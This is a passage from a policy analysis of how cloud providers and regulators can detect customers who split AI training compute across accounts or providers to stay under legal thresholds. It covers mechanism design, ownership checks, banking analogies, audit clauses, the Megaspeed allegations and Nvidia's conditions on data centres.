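If one provider holds all three accounts, it can add them up as long as it knows they belong to the same customer. If three providers hold one each, each has an accurate report from a customer well below both thresholds. The customer may have legitimate reasons for using several providers. During a shortage, a provider may have only 350 chips to offer, and some customers use several providers so that a breakdown at one doesn't stop their work. From its own side, a single provider can't distinguish these customers from those who are splitting, which means dividing compute so that each part stays below a threshold.

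Under the EU's law, the developer must add up all the compute that went into the model, whoever owned the chips, so this customer must notify the European Commission. The regulator lacks only the evidence. The American remote-access rule has a larger gap. It counts access at a single data centre or across linked ones, as WilmerHale notes, but it doesn't appear to add up access at centres run by unrelated companies. Three such centres could therefore each serve the same restricted customer and all stay below 12 million TPP. American export regulations forbid acts intended to evade them, but it is unclear whether that covers using accounts that the rule counts separately.

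According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025), training one model across several sites has become easier. Separate contracts are therefore weaker evidence of separate models than they used to be.

### Why truthful rules fail when a customer has several names

The pricing and sharing rules described earlier assume that the provider knows how many customers it has. Some of these rules stop rewarding honesty if a customer can use several names. Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002), in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, call a rule false-name-proof if every participant does best by telling the truth under a single name, whatever the others do.

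Their example applies to a provider that auctions two blocks of chips. Customer A values each block at $7 million and both at $14 million. Customer B needs both blocks for one job, so it values the pair at $12 million and a single block at nothing. A Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction gives the blocks to whoever values them most and charges each winner the value that the other bidders lose because that winner took part. If each bidder uses only one name, nobody can gain by misstating a value. A wins both blocks and pays $12 million, the value B would have gotten from them.

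But A could bid as two customers that each want one block. Each name then pays only $5 million, which is the $12 million that B would have gained if that name had not bid, minus the $7 million that the other name gains. A gets both blocks for $10 million.

Yokoo and colleagues prove that no auction can remove this problem and still always give the goods to those who value them most. The same example shows why. A name bidding for one block wins with any bid above $5 million, so a truthful rule can't charge it more than that. Two names together therefore pay at most $10 million, and the auction can't charge A more than $10 million under one name either, or A would split. If customer C, which values each block at $5.5 million, takes A's place, B should win, since B values the pair at $12 million and C values it at only $11 million. But because of the $10 million limit that keeps A from splitting,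 C can exaggerate by claiming A's values, win both blocks for at most $10 million and come out at least $1 million ahead.

False names bring no advantage in this auction if the goods are identical and each extra one is worth no more than the last. Chip-hours for answering users' requests nearly meet these conditions, but chips for a large training run don't, because a customer that needs 1,000 connected chips may have little use for 500.

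Sharing rules have a similar weakness. In the earlier example of max-min fairness, three teams that needed 2, 4 and 10 GPUs shared 12, and the team that needed 10 got 6. If that team registers as two teams needing 5 each, it gets about 6.7, which leaves less for the team that needs 4. *On Sybil-proof Mechanisms* (2024) proves that, under standard assumptions, giving everything to the highest bidder is the only rule that treats bidders alike, leaves nothing unused and gives no advantage to invented identities. That rule would be impractical for a provider with many customers.

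Queues can reward splitting too. Moulin (2004), in *Split-Proof Probabilistic Scheduling*, considers a machine that runs the shortest jobs first. If one customer has a four-hour job and another a two-hour job, the four-hour job finishes after six hours. If the first customer splits it into four one-hour jobs under different names, all four finish within four hours. Running the longest jobs first instead rewards customers for combining their jobs under one name. Moulin proposes picking the job that runs last by lottery, with chances proportional to length, and repeating the draw for the remaining jobs. The customer with four hours of work then finishes last two times in three, however many names it uses.

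*Proportional scheduling, split-proofness, and merge-proofness* (Moulin, 2008) reports that every schedule without such a lottery is open to splitting, merging or both. *On Scheduling Fees to Prevent Merging, Splitting, and Transferring of Jobs* proves that no set of fees can prevent both splitting and merging if the operator sees how long each job is but not who owns it.

Much the same conflict arises with cloud discounts. The three accounts in the table use 9.2 million GPU-hours a year, which cost $18.4 million at $2 an hour. If complying with the law costs $2 million, as in the earlier examples, an 11% discount for buying everything from one provider would cancel the gain from splitting. The same discount also encourages small customers to buy together through a reseller, so that several customers appear under one name.

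The notch at a legal threshold also rewards customers for splitting their compute among several names. The customer in the table pays $2 million if the regulator sees one customer and nothing if it sees three. A duty that rose in proportion to compute, at $200,000 for every 10^24 FLOP, would cost the same however many names the customer used. Legislators can't easily write safety duties that way, because a safety test can't be scaled in proportion to compute. Authorities and providers therefore have to find out who is behind each account.

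### Finding the common owner

BIS expects data centres to look for indirect owners so that companies can't avoid the remote-access rule through "corporate restructurings or spinoffs", according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). If three subsidiaries of one parent each open an account, a provider that checks only the name on the contract will count them as three customers.

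Banks call the person behind a company its beneficial owner. American banks generally have to identify anyone who owns at least 25% of a corporate customer, and one person who controls it. A fixed percentage is easy to apply, but it is another threshold that people can stay under, and a lender or business partner may control a company without owning any of it.

Once a provider has ownership records, it has to match accounts using details such as addresses, payment accounts and administrators. A provider with 1,000 large accounts has 499,500 possible pairs, so a method that wrongly links one pair in a thousand would produce about 500 false links. The provider should therefore ask the customer about a match, as it should about a classifier's flag.

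Which related accounts belong in one total depends on the legal rule. A training threshold applies to the compute used for each model, so two subsidiaries of the same company have separate totals if they train different models, and two unrelated companies that train a model together share one total. Under the remote-access rule, the provider adds up the capacity that a restricted company can use, regardless of the model.

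A provider could also make each new identity expensive, for example by requiring a costly check before it opens an account. This works only if the customer has to pay again for each one. *Identity Amortization* (2026) studies systems in which one resource can support many identities, and compares the cost per identity with a baseline that has the same resources and prices. If a $5,000 check on one company covers ten accounts, it adds only $500 to the cost of each. The provider should charge for the check on the owner and limit how many accounts can rely on it.

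### Resellers and linked sites

The American rule covers access through an intermediary, as National Law Review notes, so a data centre can't treat a reseller as the final customer. Suppose two resellers rent from the same foreign centre and each supplies 400 H100s to the same restricted company. Each reseller can truthfully say that it supplies this client with 6.3 million TPP. The company has 12.7 million in total, but the centre can work that out only if both resellers name the company.

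A provider can require resellers to identify clients above a certain size and to put the same requirement in their own contracts with smaller resellers. It can partly ease resellers' fear of losing these clients by promising that only its compliance staff will see the names and that it will pay damages if its sales team uses them.

Counting linked data centres together stops an operator from staying under the threshold by dividing one customer's capacity among its buildings. It also gives operators near the threshold a reason to keep their sites separate. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to assess whether BIS might count them together, and whether to separate the compute that serves restricted customers from the rest. A chip supplier may see more of a customer's total than any one operator does. If it sells to three unrelated data centres, it could receive customer checks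 from all three that name the same restricted company, but the rule doesn't appear to require the supplier to add up the figures.

### The allegations about Megaspeed

American authorities have been investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought many Nvidia chips, diverted advanced chips to China. There is a dispute over who was really behind its purchases. The allegations are not about customers splitting their computing across accounts, but they involve the same problem of hidden customers.

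Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) summarises a joint statement by the US Commerce and Justice departments. The departments said that the investigation of Megaspeed began in 2024, that Commerce investigators asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to the company, and that Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list a month later. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation.

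On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six linked companies to its Entity List, a trade blacklist. One of them is Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. According to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), Apex lent money to Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, which pledged its entire business as collateral. Alibaba says that Apex has never diverted restricted chips and that the listing is a mistake. A provider that checked only shareholders would have missed this connection, though a secured loan doesn't prove control.

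The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* (2026) reports that Singapore began a separate investigation in February 2025 into possible false declarations about servers that passed through Singapore to Malaysia. The Singaporean authorities say they learned of the American interest in Megaspeed only four months later, when BIS inspected the company in June. They found insufficient evidence that a former Megaspeed chief executive had committed offences over the declarations, but gave her a warning for playing down her role in the company. Their investigation of Megaspeed and six other people was still open in November.

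Megaspeed says that its business is lawful and, according to Financial Express' *Megaspeed breaks silence on Alice Huang* (2026), has hired outside lawyers to investigate internally. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has become more cautious. In his statement to the House on 1 December, he said that to the best of his knowledge Megaspeed did not divert chips. In the version for the Senate two days later, he said that he "did not believe" it was doing so (Hanson, 2026, *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony*). The allegations remain unproven, and as of 1 December, Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) listed no public charges or court filings.

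*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) notes that Nvidia will now require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. Verifying location would help detect diverted chips, but a hidden customer can still use a chip that is in the right building.

### Warnings well below the threshold

To deal with customers who split their compute, Egan and Heim would start with each provider's own records. As *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes their proposal, providers would track each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code.

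If a customer divides its compute among three providers, at least one must supply a third or more of the total. If the customer crosses the threshold, a warning set at a third of it will therefore always reach at least one provider. In the example, each account would pass that warning level after about nine months.

| Warning level, as a share of 10^25 FLOP | Most providers a customer could use and still set off a warning for certain | H100s that reach it in a year at 40% utilisation |
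|---|---|---|
| Half | 2 | 400 |
| A third | 3 | 267 |
| A tenth | 10 | 80 |

Plenty of ordinary companies rent 80 chips, so a low warning level has to trigger a check that takes little effort. The provider could just ask whether any computing elsewhere is going into the same model. A customer that splits its training may not have told the provider anything untrue until then, but if it answers "no", it has made a specific false statement, which can carry the contractual penalties described earlier.

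The provider has little other evidence of splitting. Kryś and colleagues suggest that it might detect splitting from the volume of data a group of machines exchanges with outside addresses, but expect this to be difficult unless providers share information. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that workload-classification software becomes less accurate when a customer distributes training across providers. It also notes that a customer turned away by one provider can spread its work over others, so a refusal may lead to splitting if no other provider hears about it.

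### How banks deal with split deposits

American banks have faced a similar problem for decades. A bank must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the Treasury. Under an aggregation rule, it must treat several transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and come to more than $10,000 in a day. A bank must therefore file a report if it knows that a customer paid in $4,000 at each of three branches on the same day. Splitting deposits to avoid the report is a crime, even if the customer earned the money lawfully. In 1994 the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors had to prove the defendant knew that splitting was illegal, and Congress removed that requirement the same year.

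A customer who pays $4,000 into each of three different banks triggers no cash report. The Treasury can't add up reports that no bank had to file, so it relies on banks to notice suspicious patterns. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act protects banks from liability when they share information with one another about suspected money laundering. Avellar and Grunewald cite Section 314(b) as a model for cloud providers.

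| Banking rule | How well it would suit compute |
|---|---|
| Add up one customer's transactions within a bank | Well, but over months or years instead of a day |
| Punish splitting as an offence in itself | Partly, since customers have ordinary reasons to use several providers and intent is hard to prove |
| Let institutions share suspicions under legal protection | Partly, since some providers compete with their customers |
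| Count a fixed sum of money | Well for TPP, but badly for FLOP, which depends on utilisation and on which model the work was for |

Customers also have more reason to split compute than most people have to split deposits. A cash report has almost no effect on an honest depositor, while crossing a training threshold brings expensive duties, and crossing the American one may mean losing the chips. A provider should therefore not expect the banking rules to deter customers as effectively as they deter depositors.

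Making it an offence to split compute would add little to EU law, which already counts a model's total across providers. It would be more useful alongside the American rule, which counts each unrelated data centre separately. To be fair to customers, legislators would have to limit the offence to those who split their compute to avoid a duty.

The banks' aggregation rule also depends on what the bank knows, so a similar rule for compute could reward cloud providers for not asking whether accounts belong to the same customer. BIS's broader definition of knowledge would suit compute better.

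### Who should hold the total

Avellar and Grunewald propose that each provider calculate its customers' cumulative FLOP from allocation logs, bills and usage records. They think providers would probably need a platform for sharing this information, because a customer could use several providers at once.

A regulator or an independent body could add up each customer's compute across providers. Every month, each provider would send the body the ultimate owner, chip type and chip-hours of every customer above a reporting level. A standard company code, such as the Legal Entity Identifier that financial regulators introduced after the 2008 crisis, would let the body match records without comparing spellings of names. If a customer used 9.2 million H100-hours through three accounts, the body would see the total under one owner. At full speed those hours could amount to 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so the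 body would know only that the customer could have crossed the EU threshold, and would have to ask what the chips were used for.

The reporting level has to be below the legal threshold. Otherwise customers could split their compute into amounts too small to be reported, as people split bank deposits to avoid reports to the Treasury. The total will also leave out computing that customers do on their own chips. Egan and Heim suggest that a scheme might eventually cover companies that use large amounts of their own compute and require them to keep similar records.

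Competition law is an obstacle to providers sharing customer information directly. If they told one another who rents how much, they could use the information to fix prices or agree not to pursue each other's customers. Even providers with no such plans may refuse to share if they fear an investigation, so Egan and Heim ask the US government to publish guidance on sharing information under antitrust law. A central body lowers the risk because providers send it figures and get no customer lists back. However, a provider then learns less about its own customers than a bank can through section 314(b).

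Confidentiality is easier to handle if the law requires the reports, since a legal duty normally overrides a contractual promise of secrecy. A voluntary scheme would need each customer's consent, and customers that split their compute on purpose are the least likely to give it. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites a think tank, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, which judged KYC checks by cloud providers incompatible with other rules, such as those on privacy. This objection is strongest for the names and documents of individual owners. A company's monthly chip-hours contain almost no personal information, so the body could leave the identity documents with the providers and collect only the code.

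The commercial risk is more serious. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all rent out computing and develop AI models. A provider that saw a rival developer triple its rented chips could guess that a new model was coming, and the rival might well stop renting from anyone who reported the figure. A central database would also attract spies, because it would show which companies have the most computing and when they add more. The body should therefore collect no prices or project descriptions, and delete the records of customers that turn out to be far below every threshold.

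The cost depends heavily on how many customers the scheme covers. A cutoff at a third of the EU's 10^25 threshold would cover a company that runs 267 H100s for a year, while a cutoff at a third of the 10^26 threshold in California, New York and South Korea would cover only those running about 2,700. A regulator could test the idea cheaply by starting with the higher cutoff, where there are few customers to ask and each has a compliance department that can answer.

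## Writing and using audit rights

A customer can misreport its chips to a provider unless someone can inspect the records behind its answer. An audit right is a contract clause that lets the provider do this by obliging the customer to open its records. Large cloud companies already have such clauses, but they seem to have written them mainly to catch unlicensed software and banned uses, so the clauses omit much of what a provider needs to check compute.

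### Terms that customers already accept

Microsoft's standard customer agreement has one of the fuller audit clauses. Customers must keep records of the products they use, and Microsoft may check them "at any time upon 30 days' notice", either itself or through an independent auditor who has promised confidentiality. The customer must hand over documents and give "visual access to systems running the Products". Microsoft pays for the check unless 5% or more of the customer's use was unlicensed, in which case the customer must repay the cost and buy the missing licences at 125% of the current price. Microsoft explained in a 2017 FAQ on volume licences that accounting firms, or consultants in some countries, carry out these reviews and that it may select any volume customer.

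Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has a much shorter clause in its service terms. It requires customers to supply information about their content "as reasonably requested by us to verify your compliance", and sets no notice period or division of costs. The AWS customer agreement makes customers responsible for what their own users do and requires them to immediately suspend any user they find breaking the terms. Google has relied partly on software to verify use. Google Cloud's *Service Specific Terms* (2021) let some of its programs send metering data back to Google and barred customers from disabling this.

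| Point to settle | Microsoft | AWS, in the clauses above | A clause for compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | None needed | A reasonable request | Random selection, or a stated cause |
| Scope | Microsoft's products | The customer's content | All compute for a declared model, plus owners and clients |
| Records | Records of use, for no set period | Not set | Job logs, number formats and invoices, for five years |
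| Notice | 30 days | Not set | Preserve records at once; open them within ten days |
| Auditor | Microsoft or an independent firm | Not set | An independent firm that neither side picks |
| Cost | Microsoft, unless 5% or more of use was unlicensed | Not set | Provider, unless the customer abandoned the agreed method |
| Confidentiality | Findings serve only to verify compliance | Not set | Auditor passes on conclusions, which named authorities may receive |
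| Remedies | Buy licences, in some cases at 125% of the price | Customer suspends offending users | Corrected report, repeat audit, then contract penalties |
| Resellers | Customers may not rent the products out | Customer answers for its users | The same audit right at every level |

### Adapting the clause to compute

If a provider may audit only on suspicion, every audit amounts to an accusation and reveals what the provider has noticed. The provider therefore needs the right to audit some customers at random as well as for cause, such as a late report, a change of owner or repeated flags from its telemetry.

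Thirty days' notice suits software licence audits, because a company can't easily hide years of use in a month, but it is a long time during a training run. In those 30 days, the earlier customer with 2,048 H100s at 40% utilisation would add about 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of the EU's threshold, and would have time to alter its logs. A provider can instead require the customer to stop deleting records on the day it hears of the audit, then give it ten days to arrange access and call its lawyers.

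The largest gap in the existing terms is their scope. Microsoft's clause covers Microsoft's products and the AWS clause covers the customer's content, so neither clearly lets the provider ask for the customer's invoices from rival providers. Without those invoices, an auditor can't check the total computing used to train a model. The auditor also needs a list of training runs, their hours and number formats, and the logs behind the claimed utilisation. It doesn't need the training data, the code or the finished model, and a customer will sign more readily if the contract explicitly excludes them.

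The contract also has to define the quantities that the auditor will check. Nvidia's *Requirements for AI Clouds* (2026), which covers companies that rent computing to Nvidia, separately defines reserved, delivered, allocated, healthy, available and in-use capacity. It also requires methods that let both sides compute the same result. For dedicated machines, the metering must be accurate to within 0.1% a month. On the 4.9 million chip-hours of the 100-day rental, that would be an error of at most about 4,900 chip-hours. But a chip counts as "in use" once somebody assigns it to a running machine, however little work it does. A provider that copied these definitions would count hours accurately but would not measure utilisation.

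Retention periods need the same attention. Nvidia asks these companies to keep audit logs for at least 30 days. If the customer with the 100-day run kept its logs only that long, it would have deleted the first 70 days of evidence by the time the run finished. Five years is a reasonable period, since American export regulations already require parties to controlled transactions to keep records that long.

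Microsoft's 5% trigger for shifting costs would be unfair if a provider applied it to FLOP, because honest estimates can differ by far more. The European Commission tolerates errors of 30%. A better test is whether the customer used the agreed method. The surcharge is also a weak deterrent. A customer that skips licences worth $100,000 owes $125,000 if caught, so by the earlier penalty condition it gains from skipping them unless the chance of detection is at least 80%. Most of the deterrence must therefore come from having to repay the audit costs and from the other remedies that Microsoft reserves.

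The penalty for refusing an audit has to be at least as severe as the penalty for failing one, or customers with bad records will refuse. After a failed audit, a provider can first require a corrected report and a second audit at the customer's expense, and reserve the deposits and suspensions described earlier for customers that obstruct or fail the second audit.

Confidentiality terms can defeat the purpose of an audit if the provider copies them unchanged from another company's contract. Microsoft, for example, promises to use what it learns "solely to verify compliance". A foreign data centre with the same terms could audit a customer, discover that it has a Chinese parent company, and be unable to volunteer this to its chip supplier, even though BIS expects the supplier to ask. The clause should name the suppliers and authorities that may receive findings. It should also leave the underlying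 records with the auditor and not the provider, whose staff may be building a model that competes with the customer's.

Contracts with resellers need an explicit term that lets the provider audit the reseller's clients. Microsoft avoids the need for one by forbidding customers to rent out its products, while AWS makes the customer responsible for its users but, in these clauses, gives itself no right to audit them. Mondaq's 2026 advice to data centre operators warns that they may be liable under export rules for sanctioned users who gain access through tenants or sub-tenants. A provider can require each reseller to include a clause in its own contracts giving the provider the same audit right. The auditor can then visit the reseller's client and report a conclusion to the provider, naming the client only if it turns out to be restricted.

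### Why some reports need no audit

Auditing every customer would be slow and expensive, and economists have worked out which reports a checker can skip. Robert Townsend's 1979 paper on costly state verification considers an investor who can learn how much a business earned only by paying to inspect its books. The best contract resembles an ordinary loan. If the business repays the agreed $110, the investor doesn't inspect, whether the business earned $120 or $500. If the business claims it can't repay, the investor inspects the books and takes whatever money it finds. A business that has the money gains nothing by claiming otherwise, because the claim triggers an inspection. Townsend also noted that inspecting only some of these claims, at random, can be cheaper.

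A customer that reports a model above a legal threshold is like a borrower who repays a loan in full. The customer has accepted the whole legal duty, so nobody needs to check whether it used 1.1 or 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Audits are worthwhile only for reports that would exempt the customer from that duty.

Jennifer Reinganum and Louis Wilde applied similar reasoning to income tax in 1985. In their model, the tax authority announces a cut-off and audits only people who report less income than that. They found that this does at least as well as auditing at random. People who earn less than the cut-off report truthfully because they expect an audit, and richer people report just enough to avoid one. The authority therefore audits only people it knows to be honest, but it must keep doing so because richer people would report less if it stopped.

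A provider whose audits work will eventually have trouble justifying them. After two years without a false report, someone in its finance department will propose cutting the audits, and the proposal will look sensible. The provider or its regulator should therefore fix the number of audits several years in advance.

### Dividing a fixed audit budget

Applied literally, the cut-off rule means auditing reports below the threshold and none above it. Nearly every cloud customer is below it, but the chip-hour ceiling described earlier removes most of them from the audit list. For example, a hypothetical provider has 166 customers that could have crossed the threshold but report that they didn't. Each audit costs $50,000, so the provider's $1 million budget covers 20.

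All 166 reports bring the same benefit if they are false, as any figure under the threshold avoids the duty. They aren't equally easy to disprove. A customer that used slightly more than 10^25 FLOP and reports 9 × 10^24 has told a lie that fits its bills and power readings. If it reports 3 × 10^24, it has to explain why its chips did less than a third of the work that the other evidence suggests. Suppose the chances of exposing such a customer are these:

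| Reported total (FLOP) | Customers | Chance that routine checks expose the lie | Chance that an audit exposes it if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 × 10^24 | 30 | 0% | 60% |
| 5 to 8 × 10^24 | 36 | 10% | 80% |
| Below 5 × 10^24 | 100 | 20% | 90% |

The overall chance of detection in each group is

routine chance + (1 − routine chance) × share of the group audited × audit's chance

A customer that has decided to lie will report a figure in the group with the lowest chance, so the provider should judge a plan by that group. The last column below applies the earlier penalty condition with a compliance cost of $2 million.

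| Plan for the 20 audits | Chance of detection: top, middle, bottom group | Penalty needed to deter a lie |
|---|---|---|
| Same share of every group | 7%, 19%, 29% | $25.7 million |
| All 20 in the top group | 40%, 10%, 20% | $18 million |
| 11 in the top, 6 in the middle, 3 in the bottom | 22%, 22%, 22% | $7.1 million |

Spreading the audits evenly leaves the easiest lie almost unchecked. Putting them all just below the threshold is only somewhat better, because a customer can report 7 × 10^24 instead and run a 10% risk. The mixed plan gives more than half the audits to the 18% of customers nearest the threshold and assigns the rest at random among the others. The provider can publish this plan because a liar has no better odds in one group than in the other.

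The percentages are guesses, and a provider would have to replace them with figures from its own experience. If a tenth of the customers in the bottom group were lying, three perfect audits a year would catch none of them in almost three-quarters of years. The provider would therefore need many years of random audits to estimate how common false reports are, though the threat of an audit can discourage lying without that estimate.

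Most customers just under the threshold will probably be honest. Some will have deliberately kept their models small, which is legal. A provider should tell the customers it selects that their reported figure put them in a group with a higher audit rate, and that they are not being accused of anything. It should also set aside a separate budget for audits that follow specific evidence, or one complicated case could use up the money for all the planned audits.

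The American remote-access rule calls for auditing different customers. The provider already knows a customer's aggregate TPP from the contract, so a restricted company that rents 757 H100s has no quantity to misstate. A customer is freed from the licence requirement by its statement about who owns it and whom it serves. Providers should therefore mainly audit customers that can use more than 12 million TPP at foreign sites and say that no restricted company is behind them. Among these, a provider might prioritise resellers, recently founded companies and companies whose bills somebody else pays. It should also audit some smaller accounts at random, since several of them may have the same owner.

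### Gujarat's experiment with auditors

An audit helps only if the auditor reports honestly. Some of the best evidence on this comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain industrial plants have to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who knew that reporting high emissions might lose them the next contract.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test another arrangement, and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Their two-year experiment covered 473 plants, about half of which stayed under the old system. For the rest, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent independent technicians to repeat a sample of the readings.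 In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate work.

Under the old system, auditors placed 73% of their readings for particulates (soot and dust) in a narrow band just below the legal limit. Only 19% of the independent technicians' readings fell in that band. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, but the technicians found that 59% did. Actual emissions were spread widely on both sides of the limit.

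Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully in the new one, where the researchers assigned and paid them, so the improvement didn't come only from choosing better auditors. Plants under the new audits cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made most of the cuts.

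The researchers changed how auditors were assigned, paid and re-checked all at once, so a cloud provider can't learn from the experiment which change mattered most. The auditors were also measuring smoke and waste water, for much smaller clients than an AI developer. A global accounting firm has more reputation to lose, though it also earns more from a large client. The incentive to please whoever pays probably generalizes to audits of cloud customers better than the experiment's percentages do.

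Letting the cloud provider choose the auditor wouldn't remove this incentive, because a provider has little to gain from exposing a large customer and might well prefer an auditor who finds little. Providers could instead pay auditors through a common fund, with an industry body or regulator assigning them by lottery and excluding firms that do other work for the provider or the customer. Having a second auditor re-check four of the 20 audits in the example would add at most $200,000, and probably less, because that auditor could repeat only the utilisation measurements.

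### IBM's bargain over measurement

Software companies can get measurements without auditing every customer. IBM prices many programs by the number of processor cores they could run on. A customer that uses a virtual machine to confine a program to eight cores of a 32-core server would normally owe for all 32. Under sub-capacity licensing, IBM charges it for only eight if it meets some conditions. The customer generally has to install IBM's License Metric Tool within 90 days of starting, produce a report at least every quarter and keep the reports for two years. IBM doesn't charge for the tool, and lets some small customers count by hand.

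At 70 of IBM's licence units per core, the customer owes for 560 units if it can produce the reports and 2,240 if it can't. The customer therefore has a strong reason to keep measuring, and IBM doesn't need to prove that the program used more than eight cores.

A cloud provider could offer its large customers similar terms, recording every rental as if it ran at full speed unless the customer used an agreed measuring tool. The 100-day rental would then be recorded as 1.75 × 10^25 FLOP, or as 7.0 × 10^24 if the customer's reports supported 40% utilisation. This applies the earlier idea of presuming that large customers are above the threshold until their logs show otherwise, and it puts customers who don't report at a disadvantage, with no finding of guilt needed.

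The comparison with IBM has limits. IBM counts the cores available to a program, which is closer to counting TPP than FLOP and much easier than measuring utilisation. IBM also sets its own prices, so it can bill a customer for a missing report. A cloud provider's record can't create a duty under the EU's law, which depends on the compute actually used for the model. The provider would have to set its own consequence for a missing report, such as an audit at the customer's expense. Under IBM's rule, an honest customer that forgot to install the tool could owe four times as much. A provider would also still need some audits, because a tool can't measure machines it isn't installed on.

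### Nvidia's conditions for data centres

A cloud provider may also have to meet conditions set by its chip supplier. In November 2026, news outlets reported two conditions that Nvidia had placed on companies that rent out its chips. Nvidia needs no new law to impose them, because it can refuse to sell to companies that don't comply.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Nvidia requires cloud companies to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers. The limit applies worldwide, but only to new contracts. TechRadar's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* adds that Nvidia's sales staff and regional managers had been passing it on verbally since the summer. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the report when AFP asked, according to Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia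 orders partners to cut China exposure*.

A verbal limit is a poor basis for an audit because it is unclear what it measures. Tom's Hardware refers to a share of services and TechRadar to a share of revenue. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia warns chip buyers of legal risks tied to China AI access* cites a CNBC report, which Reuters couldn't verify, that Nvidia wouldn't sell to customers renting more than 50% of their GPUs to Chinese companies. These measures can give different results. If Chinese customers rent 55% of a centre's chips at $1.60 an hour and others rent the rest at $2.40, the Chinese customers account for about 45% of the revenue. The centre would exceed a 50% limit on chips but not on revenue.

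Meeting Nvidia's limit wouldn't make a centre lawful either. A foreign centre with 10,000 H100s that rents 40% of them to one restricted company is within the limit, but it gives that company access to about 63 million TPP, more than five times the American threshold. The limit resembles the older 50% test that BIS now applies to a data centre's main user. A compliance lead who uses Nvidia's limit instead of the newer rule will miss most of the centres that need a licence.

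The other condition concerns Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's software for monitoring groups of GPUs. An operator installs a small program on each machine, which reports on the chips and can help verify that nobody has tampered with them. Nvidia introduced the software as opt-in. In early November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report that companies in the region now have to enrol to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners, a status that brings a public endorsement and preferred access to scarce chips. It was unclear whether existing partners had to enrol. About ten days later, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* described enrolment as a condition for keeping the status.

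This bargain resembles IBM's, in which a company gets something valuable for running the supplier's measuring tool. It works best while chips are scarce, because preferred access is worth less in a glut. The tool can help show where chips are and how heavily they are used, but the provider's customers still have to disclose who they are and whom they serve. Nvidia also profits from selling more chips, so a regulator should treat its monitoring as useful evidence from an interested party, as it would a provider's.

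### Public powers behind a private clause

A private auditor can ask for records, but only an authority can punish a company that has no contract to lose. In the EU, that authority is the Commission, acting through its AI Office. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can require the developer of a general-purpose model to hand over its technical documentation and any further information needed to assess compliance. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model if that information isn't enough, or to investigate systemic risk. The Office can do the evaluation itself or appoint independent experts, and it can demand access through the model's interface or by other means, including access to the source code.

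Under Article 101, the Commission can impose the fines described earlier on developers that break the underlying duties, refuse a request, refuse access for an evaluation, or supply incorrect or misleading information. A developer that gave its cloud provider and the Commission different computing totals would therefore risk a fine if the Commission saw both. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

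These powers apply to the developer, and the Act doesn't give the Commission the same power over a company that only rents out chips. A provider's audit clause can help by requiring the customer to consent in advance to the provider sharing the customer's contract, chip-hours and audit findings with the Commission. Without that consent, the provider might have to break a promise of secrecy to help an investigation.

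BIS can check data centres more directly. It can ask for the records that export regulations oblige companies to keep, and its officers can visit foreign sites, usually with the host government's cooperation, to confirm that chips are at the locations declared in the paperwork. It can also refuse future licences, which matters more to most operators than a visit. An operator with signed ownership statements and audit records can show them to visiting officers, including as evidence that it didn't know about a customer's hidden owner.

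American legislators have been moving towards compulsory outside audits of AI developers. In June 2026, Tech Times reported on a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Twice a year, a federally licensed verification organisation would audit each developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The auditors would see non-public material and report directly to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office. Illinois had already passed SB 315, a bill centred on independent audits.

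The draft would fine a developer up to $1 million a day for materially misleading an auditor. At the maximum fine, a six-month violation would cost about $182 million, so if compliance cost $2 million, a 1% chance of detection would roughly satisfy the penalty condition. The audits would examine how developers manage risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and a model's compute would matter mainly as background. The draft also bars auditors from having ties to the companies they check. Gujarat's auditors had a simpler conflict of interest because the plants could choose and dismiss them, and a licence alone wouldn't prevent that.

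## Judging the scheme: signs of misreporting, burdens and objections

An audit tests one customer's report at a time, but a regulator can also study all the reports together. Many small understatements that each look reasonable can form a visible pattern near a legal threshold.

### The bunching test

To detect bunching just below a threshold, economists estimate how many reports would fall in each range if the threshold didn't exist, and compare those estimates with the actual numbers. The table applies the test to 130 invented models and the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

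| Reported training compute (10^24 FLOP) | Models reported | Smooth prediction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–7 | 25 | 24 | +1 |
| 7–8 | 20 | 21 | −1 |
| 8–9 | 22 | 18 | +4 |
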